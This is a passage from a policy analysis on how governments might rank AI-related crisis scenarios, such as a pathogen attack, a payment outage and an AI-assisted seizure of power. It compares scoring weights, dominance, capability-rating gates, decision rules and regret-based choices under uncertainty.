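| Pathogen attack | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Payment outage | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The pathogen attack ranks first with equal weights, but tripling the weight on speed puts the outage first. Tripling the weight on irreversibility instead moves the seizure of power from last place to second. Only the weights differ between these rankings. An emergency planner who has to act within days might reasonably favor speed, and someone who cares mostly about the long-term future might favor irreversibility.

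Equal weighting also rests on a judgment, that one extra point of speed matters exactly as much as one extra point of irreversibility, which nobody has shown. The points themselves are uneven too. The outage reaches its threshold in ten days and scores 3 for speed, while a seizure of power that takes five years scores 1, so the outage is about 180 times faster but scores only three times as high.

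Small disagreements over scores can also change the ranking. If one team member thinks the pathogen attack needs a trained group and gives it a 2 for few attackers, its total falls to 7 and it ties with the outage.

Adding scores also lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another. A teenager who takes a school's website offline for an hour acts alone and causes fast, reversible harm. That could score 3 for speed, 1 for reversibility and 3 for concentration, for a total of 7, which is higher than the total for the seizure of power. The team can avoid this by first excluding every scenario below the catastrophe threshold. But even for the remaining scenarios, the total leaves out how likely each one is and how much harm it does, so the government can't use the total alone to decide where to spend its money.

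### Profiles, dominance and different weights

The simplest alternative is to keep the scores separate. A planner can see from a profile of 3, 1, 3 that the outage needs a quick response and that most of the damage is repairable, but can't tell either from a total of 7.

Profiles can still support some rankings. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as worrying on every property and more worrying on at least one. In these profiles, the pathogen attack dominates the seizure of power because it is faster, needs fewer attackers and scores the same on irreversibility. No set of positive weights can reverse that order. Neither the outage nor the pathogen attack dominates the other, because the outage is faster but easier to undo.

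Whether one scenario dominates another depends on which properties the profile includes. If the team added severity and scored the pathogen attack 2 and a permanent dictatorship 3, the pathogen attack would no longer dominate. Each added property makes dominance rarer, so a complete profile may leave most scenarios unranked.

Leaving out a property can cause the opposite problem. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both axes of their loss-of-control graph, so a scenario with a higher estimated cost always ranks higher on both.

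When neither scenario dominates, the team can work out which weights would change the order. The outage beats the pathogen attack by one point on speed and loses by two on irreversibility, so it comes first only if speed has more than twice the weight of irreversibility. Both score 3 on few attackers, so the weight on that criterion makes no difference. If every possible split of the weights were equally likely, the pathogen attack would come first in two-thirds of them.

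This is more useful than a single ranking because people can argue about something specific. Someone who ranks the outage first has to defend weighting speed more than twice as heavily as irreversibility. The team should test changes to the scores in the same way, since agreeing on the weights doesn't help if the scores are wrong.

### Comparing responses instead of scenarios

In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against each scenario in their deliberately varied set, because governments can buy only ways of dealing with scenarios. A capability combines an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system.

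Each rating starts with three yes-or-no questions, or gates:

1. Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
2. Could a competent government deploy it in time without specific preparation?
3. Would the response fail without it?

The team then rated how much the capability helps and the harm or cost of using it, each on a scale from 1 to 3. They chose such a coarse scale because, with so few raters, they preferred a reliable ranking to finer but noisier scores. They wrote down their reasons before giving each rating.

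Speed matters at the second gate. The team finds the earliest point in the scenario at which the capability is needed and could reach its target, and a good-faith government would know to use it and agree to do so. They then move forward to the last point before delay makes the capability less effective or more harmful. If the government could not get the capability ready by then, it has to prepare in advance.

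For example, suppose investigators link the payment attackers to an AI developer on day 2 of the outage. Forcing the developer to cut them off would help as much on day 6 as on day 2, but much less after that, because the attackers would have finished the work they needed AI for. A government without the legal power to force the cutoff has until day 6 to get it. If emergency legislation takes three weeks, the capability fails the gate.

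A scenario that unfolds slowly can still fail the test. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control, at 62 percent, and was much wider for power concentration than for cyber scenarios. Extra time helps little if no institution has the relevant powers. The method also assumes that the government acts in good faith, so it may be too optimistic about cases where the head of government is the person seizing power.

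A government can apply different decision rules to the ratings. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's conditions.

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is needed, helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It has a major effect and no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
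| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in existential scenarios |

Most rules ranked the responses in nearly the same order. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under almost all of them. The main exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in only 4 percent of scenarios. Cutting off deployed AI systems met it in 32 percent, the highest share of any response. Coordination seems to help a little in almost all scenarios, while containment matters in fewer but can change the outcome.

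If this stability held up, a government could start preparing before its ministers agreed on how much risk to accept. But the rankings are similar partly because the rules share conditions. Any capability that meets the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule also meets the no-regret rule, and four of the five rules require at least partial help.

Mengesha and colleagues also counted the capabilities essential to each scenario. The count varied as much within a class of threat as between classes. This suggests that comparing biology with cyber is often a mistake, because two cyber scenarios can make very different demands on a government. The variation is also a reason for caution about rankings of broad categories, such as the one from the survey of 272 experts.

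These results come from a small pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team did the rating themselves instead of using a large expert panel. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, so the worst-case rule rests on very little data. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the specific ranking tentative. The pilot shows that the method can produce a ranking, but another team might get a different one.

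### Ranking or planning for several futures

A government that refuses to rank scenarios by likelihood must still choose what to fund. Suppose it can afford either a second payment route or a trained emergency team. The route would save $2 billion in a payment outage and nothing in a pathogen attack. The team would save $0.5 billion in an outage and $5 billion in a pathogen attack.

If the yearly chance is 5 percent for the outage and 0.5 percent for the pathogen attack, the expected savings are:

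Payment route: 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million a year

Emergency team: 0.05 × $0.5 billion + 0.005 × $5 billion = $50 million a year

The route is the better choice unless the chance of a pathogen attack is above 1.5 percent, so the experts only need to agree on whether the chance is above that figure.

One way to choose without probabilities is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the savings lost by picking the wrong measure. Choosing the route could lose the government $5 billion in savings if a pathogen attack happens, while choosing the team could lose it $1.5 billion if an outage happens, so this rule favours the team.

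This rule ignores probabilities, so it would favour the team even if the chance of a pathogen attack were one in a billion. Ignoring them protects a government from relying on bad forecasts, but it also prevents planners from using good ones. They would waste money if they gave common ransomware attacks the same weight as an attack nobody has attempted.

The opposite mistake is to rank risks by indefensible probabilities and then prepare for the exact scenario at the top. Even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as written, so Mengesha and colleagues look for capabilities that help in many scenarios and for cheap protection against the worst ones.

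The British government already ranks acute risks, but it also prepares for consequences that many of them share, such as disruption to essential services. For AI, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers five possible futures. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that they range from slower progress than expected to a take-off with rapid growth, widespread job losses and severe risks. Mengesha and colleagues found that every scenario in their set could occur in at least two of these futures, although this was only a first attempt at matching them.

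Governments have less need to compare the probabilities of different scenarios when a measure costs little. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, and checking which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. They describe both steps as relatively budget-neutral, so a government could take them without first deciding whether a pathogen attack is more likely than a payment outage. The power to shut down a widely used AI system is harder to justify without estimating probabilities, because using it could disrupt hospitals and businesses unconnected to the attack.
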